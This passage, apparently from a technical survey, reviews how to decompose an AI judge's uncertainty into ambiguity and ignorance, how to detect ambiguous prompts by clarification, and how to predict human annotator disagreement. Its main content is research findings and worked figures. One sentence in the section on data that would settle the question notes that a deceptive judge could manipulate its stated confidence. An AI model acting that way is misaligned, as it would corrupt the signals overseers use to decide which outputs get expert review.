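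Pairs with the same five votes could get very different results from a larger group of workers. For example, two pairs each had three votes for "follows" and two for "neither". In one, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the second sentence reads "A woman is listening to music." Of the 100 new workers, 93 chose "neither". In the other, a person is gliding with a parachute, and the second sentence describes the person as "falling to safety". The new workers split 50 to 50 on that pair.

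Lail used half of each item's labels for fitting and purchases, and kept the other half to measure errors. Items started with zero to ten visible labels. Each rule then chose 10% of the items, or 311, to receive more labels. The table shows the total error removed. An item's error is the sum of the differences between the estimated and actual shares for the three labels.

| Which items get labels | Error removed | Advantage over entropy (95% interval) |
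|---|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 | 6.8 (1.7 to 11.9) |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 | 6.1 (0.0 to 12.4) |
| Highest value of one label | 12.7 | 4.5 (−2.2 to 9.4) |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 0.1 (−5.5 to 5.6) |
| Highest entropy in the judge's prediction | 8.2 | – |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 | −0.1 (−5.8 to 5.1) |
| Highest entropy after adding labels | 6.9 | −1.2 (−6.0 to 3.3) |

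The epistemic ranking removed 83% more error than the entropy ranking, which did no better than random choice. But labelling the items that had the fewest existing labels did almost as well as the epistemic ranking. The difference between the two was 0.7, with an interval from −6.3 to 7.1, so either could be better.

Lail's main comparison, planned before the experiment, was between the value of one label and entropy, and its result was inconclusive. The 83% figure comes from one of several other comparisons, so it is more likely to be partly luck. The advantage over entropy was clearer when the rules chose 20% of the items, and inconclusive when they chose less than 10%. All the intervals come from redrawing labels on the same items, so they don't show how much the results would vary with new items.

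The improvement was also small compared with the judge's error. It removed 15.0 units of error across 311 items, or about 0.05 per item, while the judge's average error was 0.46. Two halves of the crowd's labels differed by only 0.16, so the judge was far from predicting how people would divide, even though its stated confidence averaged 90.

### Why counting labels worked as well

The regression gave nearly every item a trust close to five, mostly between about four and six. The number of labels varied more, from zero to ten, so it accounted for most of the variation in α₀, and the epistemic ranking mostly followed the label count. Lail suggests that short, everyday sentences provide little information for the familiarity features. The experiment therefore supports taking account of existing labels, but it barely tests whether the method can find gaps in a judge's knowledge.

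A team would need that untested part most often. New outputs usually have no labels, so a rule that counts labels can't distinguish them. If the trust is also the same for every item, so is α₀, and the epistemic score ranks items in almost the same order as entropy. In simulations with equal trust and equal numbers of labels, the method had no advantage. It can improve on entropy for new outputs only if the features predict where the judge is ignorant.

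Earlier research shows why counting labels is a strong rule and how to improve on it. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) found that labelling the items with the fewest labels produced more accurate data in the long run than choosing items by the entropy of their existing labels. They simulated labellers who were right 60% of the time, and choosing by entropy kept sending these labellers back to the same few items. An item with 600 votes to 400 has high entropy even though the majority is almost certainly right, while an item with three matching but wrong votes has zero entropy and is never relabelled.

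Sheng and colleagues did better still by estimating the chance that an item's majority label was wrong and combining this with a model's uncertainty. Across 12 datasets, classifiers trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% for the fewest-labels rule. However, the researchers assumed that every item has one true label. If the votes on an item are evenly split, each verdict has an estimated 50% chance of being wrong, whether there are ten votes or a thousand. The part of their score based on existing labels would therefore keep prioritizing the necklace for more labels.

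*ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) gives lower priority to disputed items that already have many labels. It scores items by combining a classifier's prediction with the existing labels, weighted by how reliable each annotator seems. On CIFAR-10H, using labels from real people, it trained more accurate image classifiers than a rule that picks the items with the fewest labels. This makes it more plausible that a good measure of familiarity would improve on counting labels. But the test measured accuracy against one correct label per image, not how well the method learned how people's labels were split.

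### The data that would settle it

Even a clear win on ChaosNLI would have been weak evidence about expert review. The crowd workers had to pass test questions, but they typically spent 10 to 13 seconds on a pair, far less than an expert needs for a proof. Lail tried only one judge model and one prompt design. A deceptive judge could also manipulate some of the signals the trust depends on, such as its stated confidence. Lail works for Composo AI, an evaluation company, so has a commercial interest in methods like this one, though the code and data are public.

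A decisive test needs items that vary in how familiar they are to the judge, with many labels on each to show how the pool divides. Lail knows of no public dataset with both, and proposes naming the fewest-labels rule as the main competitor before anyone sees the results. To represent expert review, the test would need labels from qualified people. It should also include items that start with no labels, because label counts can't distinguish between them and the method would have to rely on its estimate of trust.

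With 20 expert labels per item, the standard error for an evenly split pool would be about 11 percentage points, small enough to tell most items like the necklace from those like the lemma. Labeling 200 proofs this way, at 45 minutes per label, would take 3,000 hours, about three times the work that went into *QEDBENCH*. The same number of labels for short medical answers, at five minutes each, would take about 330 hours.

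## Detecting ambiguous prompts by clarifying them

An AI judge's verdicts on some items are split because the prompt leaves out a fact, such as whether the user in the PostgreSQL example wanted a description of a server or an imitation of one. A team can look for such prompts without expert labels by filling in the missing fact in different ways. If the judge chooses the description when the prompt specifies an explanation, and the imitation when it specifies a simulation, the original wording probably caused the split.

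Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. The measurement uses only the text a model produces, so it works with commercial models.

### How the method works

Hou and colleagues apply the method to questions that a model has to answer. A clarification model, which may be the same one, writes several clarifications, each settling the meaning of the question in one way. The answering model then answers each clarified version ten times, and answers with the same meaning count as one. The average over all the versions is the overall prediction, and its entropy has two parts:

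H[y] = I(y; c) + E_c H[y | c]

Here y is an answer and c is a clarification. The last term is the entropy of the answers to each clarified version, averaged over the versions. The mutual information, I(y; c), measures how much the answers differ between versions.

This is the same calculation as in BALD, with clarifications in place of models, but the two terms swap meanings. In BALD, disagreement between models answering the same prompt is a sign of ignorance. Here, one model answers several clarified versions of a prompt, and disagreement between the versions is a sign that the prompt is ambiguous. Hou and colleagues attribute the uncertainty left within each version to ignorance.

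*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", whose answer could be a team or a player. The table uses invented percentages to compare it with a question that has only one reading, about the year George III issued the Royal Proclamation on North American land.

| Question | Answers after clarification | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
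|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series, confident model | Team: Yankees 100%. Player: Yogi Berra 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| World Series, less certain model | Team: Yankees 90%, Cardinals 10%. Player: Berra 90%, DiMaggio 10% | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Royal Proclamation | 1763 50%, 1774 50%, in both versions | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows have the same entropy. A historian could settle the date with one label, but a baseball expert can't tell which question the user meant to ask.

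To use the method for expert review, a team would keep the outputs fixed and have the judge grade them under each clarification. The experiments below tested models that answer questions, so the accuracy results may not carry over to judges.

### Results on older and newer models

In the original experiments, GPT-3.5 answered 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of questions labeled as ambiguous or clear. When GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, the disagreement score distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for ordinary entropy and 0.550 for asking the model whether the question was ambiguous.

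The AUROC rose to 0.898 with the dataset's human-written clarifications, so most of the method's errors came from the clarifications it generated rather than the formula. AmbigQA notes that the ambiguity in its questions is sometimes subtle, and that many cases become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages. On a dataset of instructions that ChatGPT wrote to be obviously ambiguous, the method scored 0.813 with its own clarifications and 0.967 with that dataset's.

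Walha and colleagues measure how similar each pair of answers is, rather than sorting answers into groups with the same meaning. They then calculate the entropy from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For two equally common answers with similarity s, this gives the entropy of a split between (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers (s = 0) have an entropy of 1 bit, while two near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.8 have an entropy of 0.47 bits. A model that varies its wording therefore looks less uncertain than one that gives unrelated answers.

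They tested both versions on newer models, with GPT-4o writing the clarifications. On 200 AmbigQA questions, the AUROC rose from 0.635 to 0.692 with Phi-4 but only from 0.595 to 0.604 with Llama 4 Maverick, a difference that could easily be chance. It rose much more on the obviously ambiguous instructions, from about 0.70 to 0.86 with both models. The method requires up to 100 answers per question, ten for each of ten clarifications.

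### Uncertainty that clarification leaves behind

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they can treat the remaining uncertainty as ignorance only if all the ambiguity comes from unclear input. In the necklace question, even if the user adds that the gift is for a sister who owns both metals and likes them equally, readers may still disagree about whether the long or the short answer is better. A judge that correctly predicts an even split would keep its 1 bit of uncertainty under every clarification, and the method would count that bit as ignorance.

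Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, address this by using several models as well as several clarifications. With θ for a model, total uncertainty then has three parts:

H[y] = E_θ I(y; c | θ) + I(y; θ) + E_θ,c H[y | c, θ]

The first part, specification uncertainty, is the average disagreement between clarifications within each model. The second is the disagreement between models after averaging over clarifications, which is the BALD score. The third is the uncertainty that remains when both the model and the clarification are fixed.

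With two models and two clarifications, any of the three can account for a full bit:

- **Specification.** Both models prefer the server description under one clarification and the imitation under the other.
- **Ignorance.** One model accepts the lemma and the other rejects it, however the prompt is worded.
- **Residual ambiguity.** Both models put the necklace answers at 50/50 under every clarification.

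Clarifying the prompt would help in the first case and improving the model in the second, but neither would help in the third. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) also uses three sources of uncertainty, but its third is the randomness in how a model generates text.

Vashurin and colleagues tested this on 1,971 AmbigQA questions, using small open models to answer and GPT-5.6 Luna to write five clarifications per question. Specification uncertainty detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.52 to 0.53 for total uncertainty. They also deleted key information from reading passages and tried to detect the deletions. Specification uncertainty scored 0.77 to 0.79, but the models' total uncertainty without clarifications already scored 0.73 to 0.78. Clarifications therefore added little when enough information was missing to make the answers vary without them.

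The method was worse at separating ignorance from residual ambiguity. On clear questions, the residual part predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.81, compared with 0.54 to 0.68 for the epistemic part. These questions have accepted answers, so much of what the method counted as residual ambiguity was probably ignorance. A low epistemic score alone is therefore not a good reason to withhold an item from experts.

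### Ambiguity classifiers

Other systems try to label a prompt as ambiguous or clear. Models struggled to do this on *CLAMBER* (2024), a benchmark of about 12,000 items. In more recent tests, simple detectors often flag almost every prompt as ambiguous, or almost none.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, found both problems with Qwen2.5-14B. Given a simple prompt, the model labeled nearly all factual questions clear, so its F1 score for finding ambiguous ones was 0.04. A rule, based on how often sampled answers repeated, labeled every question ambiguous because it counted paraphrases as different answers.

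Answers can also vary without conflicting. "Rome", "Italy" and "Europe" all correctly answer "Where is the Colosseum?", whereas "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" answer different readings of "What is the capital of Georgia?" Lee and colleagues therefore call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers can't all be true under one reading. They labelled 4,703 questions this way and trained a classifier on 80% of them. The classifier first filters out malformed questions. For each remaining question, it collects ten candidate answers from a language model, estimates whether each pair conflicts, and classifies the question by the pattern of conflicts.

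The classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 for ambiguous questions on the full test set. But two-thirds of the dataset's ambiguous questions are fragments such as "where is the", which the classifier recognised almost perfectly. Its F1 score was 0.66 on well-formed ambiguous questions and 0.61 on factual questions without supporting passages, where calling every question ambiguous would have scored about 0.50.

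The definition also excludes some prompts that matter for expert review. "How should I organize my desk?" counts as clear because different pieces of advice are compatible. But two reviewers comparing the same two answers might disagree on which is better because one reviewer imagines an artist's desk and the other an accountant's. Lee and colleagues also left out questions that depend on who is asking, such as "What's my IP address?"

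*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) tries to identify why a model is uncertain from its answers, without changing the question. The proof by Tomov and colleagues rules this out for methods that use only the answers' probabilities, but the content of the answers may help. For example, if one answer names a team and another names a player, that suggests the question can be read in two ways. Answers that give different years for the same event suggest that the model doesn't know when it happened.

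AI agents face the same problem when a user's instructions are incomplete. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts an agent to score, at each step, its confidence in the next action and how incomplete it thinks the request is. If the incompleteness score is at least 0.5, the agent has to ask the user for clarification. Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as the colour of a product or the object to move.

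The F1 score for asking at the right time, averaged over five models, was 0.28 higher than with a single confidence number. It was still only 0.46 on the shopping tasks and 0.68 on the household tasks. An agent that always asked would have scored about 0.67, since half the requests were incomplete.

On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 asked too few questions and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked too many. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. DeepSeek asked about 93% of them, but only 59% of its questions were justified. Raising the threshold to 0.75 increased DeepSeek's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88 and cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A team would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each model, using prompts that people have already marked as clear or ambiguous.

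A model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reliably indicate whether a prompt was clear. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognise ambiguity when asked about it, but overwhelmingly give a direct answer when asked the question itself. Adding retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask what the user meant.

### How clarification can fail

The clarification model may miss the reading the user had in mind. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A judge that knows only the newer film would give the same answer under every clarification it wrote, so the question would look clear. The judge might also confidently mark "Sterling Holloway" as wrong.

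Tang and colleagues distinguish the readings a question allows from those a particular model knows and can answer. Larger models could answer more of the valid readings in AmbigQA, but even the best model fell well short of answering them all. The researchers argue that a model should decide whether to answer, ask or abstain based on the readings it can answer. For expert review, a team needs all the plausible readings, because the user may have meant one that the judge doesn't know.

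To guard against invented readings, the method has the model list possible answers, write a clarification that should lead to each one, and then answer the clarified questions. An answer stays on the list only if the model reliably gives it again. In seven of twelve tests, this method was better than the alternatives at recovering the set of answers a model knew. But with GPT-5.5 on ambiguous database requests, asking once for a list of plausible answers did slightly better (an F1 score of 0.52 versus 0.49). A team with a strong model could start with that simpler request. Neither approach can find readings that the model never lists.

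Rewriting a question can also hide its ambiguity, because a model has to interpret the question to rewrite it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, made small changes to questions about pictures and checked whether the answers varied. When a language model paraphrased the questions instead, the AUROC for detecting ambiguity fell from 0.708 to 0.637. Clarifications are meant to pick a reading, but if they all pick the same one, they hide the ambiguity too.

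Chen and colleagues avoid this by using fixed rules, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym. Across four datasets, the better of their two versions had an average AUROC of 0.63 to 0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.59 for the best alternative. On one dataset, 154 of the 164 ambiguous questions it missed were unclear about which object they referred to. The model often settled on one object and kept answering about it. Of the 46 clear questions it wrongly flagged, 22 asked the model to count things, which suggests the model was bad at counting.

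A clarification may also give away the answer. Suppose the clarification model rewrites the question about George III as "When did George III issue the Royal Proclamation of 1763?" The answering model will then answer 1763, and the original 1 bit of ignorance disappears from the score. If a second clarification says "of 1774", the two versions get different answers, so the method reports 1 bit of ambiguity for a clear question. A team can reduce this risk by checking whether each clarification contains the answer it produces, although some legitimate clarifications also contain theirs.

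### Repairing the prompt before review

A flagged prompt should usually go back to its author before an expert sees the output. The author knows what they meant and can often explain it in seconds. An expert would have to guess, so their label would reflect that guess as well as the output's quality. Missing details contributed to some of the preference disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied, and physicians disagreed more often when a prompt lacked context.

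Hou and colleagues suggest showing the prompt's author a short list of clarifications to choose from. In their tests, longer lists were more likely to lead to the answer the user wanted. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes a system that first finds the unclear words and then writes possible assumptions for each. This would show the prompt's author what to fix.

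Asking the author is also a quick way to handle false alarms. Chen and colleagues' detector caught 70% of the ambiguous questions in the dataset whose errors they analysed, and wrongly flagged 26% of the clear ones. At those rates, if 200 of a team's 1,000 prompts were ambiguous, it would flag about 139 ambiguous prompts and 204 clear ones. Discarding everything flagged would lose more clear prompts than ambiguous ones. Asking the author about each flagged prompt would take under six hours in total, at a minute per prompt. If experts instead reviewed the 139 ambiguous prompts without clarification, at the 45 minutes per proof in *QEDBENCH*, they would spend about 104 hours on labels that partly reflected guesses.

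If the prompt's author isn't available, the team can choose a plausible reading and write it into the prompt. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) adds context to unclear prompts as follow-up questions and answers. The added context sometimes changed the conclusions of an evaluation, and it made evaluators rely less on superficial features of the responses. When two readings are common, the team could collect labels under each and record which reading each label assumes. The team may also need new outputs, because an answer to the original prompt may not fit the clarified one.

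If a team wants to test whether a model notices missing information, it should not clarify the prompt, because that would supply the information. Reviewers should see the original prompt and judge whether the model was right to ask a question, state an assumption or answer directly.

In other cases, only an expert can tell that something is missing. A patient asking about a drug's dose may not know that the dose depends on kidney function, and a clarification model may miss this too. An expert could write the missing question once, and the team could then use it for everyone who asks about that drug.

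## Predicting annotator disagreement before labelling

Rewriting prompts can remove the disagreement that missing facts cause, but people will still differ over the necklace. A team that has kept several labels for each past item can train a model to predict how much people will disagree about a new one. This estimates the item's ambiguity separately from the AI judge's uncertainty. The judge is uncertain about both the lemma and the necklace, but a good disagreement model would predict that experts will agree on the lemma, which suggests that the judge lacks knowledge a label could supply.

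### Choosing what to predict

The simplest target is pairwise disagreement, the chance that two people will give an item different labels. If p_l is the share of annotators who chose label l, this equals 1 − Σ p_l². Like entropy, it doesn't depend on how far apart two grades are, so for numerical grades a team may prefer the variance, where c_l is the grade:

variance = Σ p_l c_l² − (Σ p_l c_l)²

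If half the experts give a proof 3 out of 7 and the other half give it 4, the variance is 0.25. If half give it 0 and half give it 7, the variance is 12.25, though the chance that two experts differ is 50% in both cases.

Predictors learn from past votes, which are only a sample of the annotator pool's opinion. If items split the pool 80 to 20, a dataset with two labels per item would show no disagreement on about two-thirds of them. This makes training harder and makes even a perfect predictor look wrong on many test items.

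### Direct prediction and classifier spread

*Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of finding patients whose doctors are likely to disagree. One is to train a classifier to predict the share of doctors who would give each grade, then calculate disagreement from those shares. The other, called direct uncertainty prediction, is to train a model on the disagreement scores themselves.

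The two designs give different predictions when doctors have information the model lacks. Suppose a kind of scan looks the same in sick and healthy patients, but their medical records always show the correct diagnosis. The classifier receives only the scan, so it correctly gives each diagnosis a 50% chance, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. Doctors with the records never disagree, so a direct model trained on their past disagreement scores for this kind of scan, all zeros, would predict zero.

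To state this generally, let o be everything the doctors see, x the part the model sees, p(o) the doctors' label shares and U the measure of disagreement:

direct prediction = E[U(p(o)) | x]

classifier's spread = U(E[p(o) | x])

All the usual measures of disagreement are concave. By Jensen's inequality, a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function, so the classifier overestimates disagreement on average. For pairwise disagreement, the excess is the variance of each label's share across cases the model can't distinguish, summed over the labels. In the scan example, the excess is 0.25 + 0.25, which accounts for all of the predicted 0.5. The classifier's spread is in effect total uncertainty, while an ideal direct model predicts only the aleatoric part.

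A constant overestimate wouldn't change a ranking, but the overestimate can vary enough between cases to destroy one. Raghu and colleagues illustrate this with points drawn equally often from two bell curves, centred at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point's label is the curve it came from. At 0 both curves are equally likely, so two labels for that point would differ half the time. At 2 or −2, one curve is 98% likely, and two labels would differ less than 4% of the time. If the models are given only a point's distance from zero, the classifier gives each curve a 50% chance at every distance, so it predicts 50% disagreement for every point. The direct model predicts the correct rate for every point, because disagreement depends only on distance from zero.

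The main test used photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors grade from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy. Most photographs had one to three grades, and on more than a fifth of them the grades disagreed about whether the patient needed a specialist. In identifying photographs with high disagreement, the direct model had an AUROC of 0.781 and the basic classifier 0.734. A stronger classifier, with a small extra network and recalibrated probabilities, reached 0.766. The direct model also used a small extra network, so the stronger classifier is the fairer comparison, and the direct model's advantage over it was about 0.015. The advantage was larger for variance, where the direct models scored 0.729 to 0.748 and both classifiers 0.706.

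Hidden information may not be the only reason the direct design performs better. Raghu and colleagues also blurred ordinary pictures and simulated more label errors on the blurrier ones. Although the model saw everything that determined the labels, the direct design still had a higher AUROC, at 0.880 against 0.758 on one set of pictures and 0.853 against 0.791 on another.

A smaller set of eye photographs had grades from many specialists, usually more than ten, and a final grade that three doctors agreed on after discussion. The predictions also helped to rank photographs by how far the individual grades were from the final one. The average direct model ranked them about as well as a sample of five doctors' grades did, and the average classifier about as well as four. The doctors who discussed these photographs did settle on a grade, so high predicted disagreement doesn't show that an item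 is contested.

### Divided preferences in reward-model data

The necklace example comes from a study of preference labels by Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether reward models can recognise such pairs. They used two datasets: MultiPref, with about 10,000 pairs of answers and four annotators per pair, and HelpSteer2, with about 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair. MultiPref's annotators said which answer they preferred and whether it was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

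A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

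| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Which piece of creative writing was better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume | 10% | 10% |
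| Safety | Whether a safety concern justified refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should have said it couldn't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Kinds of refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether an answer was wrong, or how much that mattered | 14% | 24% |

Developers usually train reward models on the majority label, which treats minority labels as errors. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models this way from an 8-billion-parameter language model and measured how strongly each favoured its preferred answer. One model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's ratings, scored strongly divided pairs more like clear wins than like ties. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they were strongly divided, and 0.86 when most called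 the pair a tie.

Small differences in reward were slightly worse than guessing at identifying pairs that annotators would disagree on, with an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.49 across two large public reward models and the ones the researchers trained. Training on every annotator's label, instead of the majority label, didn't help.

The researchers then trained reward models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. In the mean-and-variance version, the distribution is a bell curve, and the difference between two answers' rewards determines the label. A difference of less than 0.5 is a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and more than 1.5 is a significant preference. The model learns to match the share of annotators who gave each label.

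The spread lets this model distinguish pairs that annotators would call a tie from pairs that would divide them. Suppose two answers have the same average reward and their rewards are independent. If each reward has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 1.5, it predicts that only 19% will, while 24% will significantly prefer the first answer and 24% the second. An ordinary reward model would give the two answers equal rewards in both cases.

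The mean-and-variance model detected strongly divided pairs with an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted which answer people preferred as well as ordinary reward models did. A version that predicts how many annotators would give each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. It scores an answer's divisiveness by multiplying the predicted shares of 1s and 5s. Both models are clearly better than ordinary reward models at detecting divided pairs, but even the best one scores a randomly chosen agreed pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen divided pair about a third of the time.

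The labels for ties and strong preferences are important here. With nothing but votes for one answer or the other, an even split would fit equal average rewards with any spread at all. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a related result, that doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Their remedy is to find out how often each answer clears two fixed quality thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

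standard deviation = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the shares of people who put the answer above each threshold, converted to standard scores. With thresholds at −1 and 1, shares of 84% and 16% imply a standard deviation of 1, and shares of 69% and 31% imply 2. Fang and colleagues took their quality labels from other reward models and AI judges because existing datasets often lack human labels. A team that did the same would partly rely on a model's estimate of how people's judgements vary.

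A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent a pool of people where half love an answer and half hate it. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) use a network that generates sample rewards and can produce several peaks. Using items with repeated human labels, they found that the predicted distributions had more distinct peaks when people disagreed more.

AI judges were as decisive as reward models. Zhang and colleagues used a standard judging prompt that allows ties, and the judge named a winner on 74% of MultiPref's divided pairs and 73% of those with a clear human preference. When annotators were divided between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A judge's verdict is therefore little help in finding items that would divide people.

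### How much of the disagreement is in the text

In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) repeated the comparison of designs on comments that people had rated for offensiveness, hatefulness or toxicity. They trained one model to predict the variance of the ratings directly and others to predict the share of people giving each rating. The direct design had the lowest squared error, or tied for it, but was no better at ranking comments by disagreement. On hate speech, for example, its predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with the real variance, against 0.45 for the best model of rating shares. Correlations across the three datasets were about 0.3 to 0.45. The annotators and the model read the same comments, which may be why the direct design helped less here than with patients.

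Correlations were highest on the hate speech dataset, which averaged eleven annotators per comment instead of four or five, so some of the apparent error on the other datasets is probably noise in the votes. Some high scores mean little. For example, the models had an F1 of about 0.92 for predicting whether a toxicity item had any disagreement, but about 85% of the items did, so answering "yes" every time would also have scored about 0.92.

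The researchers also tried to predict when people take opposite sides, using what they call the opposition index:

opposition = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three probabilities are the shares of people giving low, high and middle ratings. The index is 1 when half choose each end of the scale and 0 when nobody chooses one of the ends. For example, one comment criticises men who call their girlfriends by slurs. Its index is 0.8 because three annotators rated it inoffensive and two rated it offensive, apparently because it repeats the slurs. The models typically predicted about 0.4 for items with a true index near 1. Such items are rare in training data, and a few careless votes can produce the same split in ratings.

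A model trained on one label per item learns much less about disagreement. *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2025) trained text classifiers on the majority labels for emotions, film reviews and hate speech, then compared the entropy of each model's predictions with the entropy of the annotators' votes.

| Training | Emotions | Film reviews | Hate speech |
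|---|---|---|---|
| One model, majority labels | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble, majority labels | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One model, full vote shares | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The table shows correlations, but the models were also tested on sorting items into ambiguous and unambiguous. The model trained on vote shares was wrong 37% of the time, the ensemble 41%, and random scoring 51%. A team with money for only one of these approaches would do better to keep the individual votes it has already paid for than to train more models on the majority labels.

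Some disagreement depends on who labels an item. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, predicted each annotator's toxicity rating and then calculated the variance of the predictions. With the text alone, the average error in the variance was 1.16. Adding the annotators' demographics and their answers to a survey about online content reduced it to 0.78.

The top three systems overall in LeWiDi-2025, a competition in predicting disagreement, took a similar approach, predicting each annotator's label first and then adding up the results. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 teams that predicted labels for sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and natural language inference. Teams could predict the share of annotators giving each label, each annotator's own label, or both. Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the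 winning system a great deal, while demographics helped hardly at all.

The systems' improvement over simple guesses varied widely. On irony, the best predictions of the share of annotators who would label an item ironic were off by about 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for assigning every item the most common split. Only the winning system predicted individual irony labels significantly better than the simple baseline. With about five labels per item, random variation in the votes could account for much of the remaining error. Gains were far larger on paraphrases and inference, where the same four people had labelled everything and written explanations that the leading systems used. All the annotators in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, as Leonardelli and colleagues point out, so the results don't show how well such systems would work for a newly hired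 expert.

### Asking a language model

A team without repeated labels could ask a language model what share of people would choose each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using models of 8 to 671 billion parameters on hate speech, emotion and HelpSteer2 data. In 95% of comparisons, estimates from asking for the share correlated better with the actual variance in human labels than estimates from sampling ten verdicts and counting them.

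On HelpSteer2, the best language model's predictions had a correlation of 0.23 with annotator disagreement. Small models trained on thousands of items with repeated labels did worse there, at 0.02 or less, but beat every language model on the other four tests, with correlations up to 0.55. Disagreement about chatbot answers seems harder to predict than disagreement about hateful or emotional posts, perhaps because the prompts cover so many subjects.

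Models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers were worse than comparable chat models at predicting strong disagreement. Their estimates were closer to the true share of dissenting annotators in only 18% of comparisons on items where at least a third had dissented, but in 62% on randomly chosen items, so they seem to overestimate agreement. In 40 examples that Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models usually assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Asking a chat model to think step by step, however, improved its predictions.

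These models date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. But Xu and Jurgens also conclude that language models' judgements disagree less than people's do, and they cite a 2026 study in which long reasoning mainly settled the final answer instead of improving the predicted split. *Beyond Hard Labels* (November 2026) cites recent work finding that models' label distributions only partly match people's.

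### Using predictions to filter and allocate

The simplest use of these predictions is to remove items likely to divide people. Zhang and colleagues did this for WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge grades answers to real users' requests. They scored each prompt by the average divisiveness of five leading models' answers and read the 50 highest-scoring prompts. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the compliant answer. Eight prompts were unclear. In six of these, one model asked the user what they meant, and that answer lost in five. They recommend examining such prompts and removing them from general tests of ability. They didn't read a random sample for comparison, so the study doesn't show how many sound prompts the filter would remove.

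Suppose an AI judge is undecided on 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are contested. Assume that a predictor has an AUROC of 0.65 on these outputs and that its scores follow bell curves of equal width for contested and other outputs. The centres of the two curves are then 0.54 standard deviations apart. The table shows how many contested outputs would be among the highest and lowest scores for this predictor, for guessing, and for a predictor as good as the one for eye photographs.

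| AUROC | Contested among the 200 highest scores | Contested among the 100 lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.65 | 67 | 8 |
| 0.78 | 97 | 2 |

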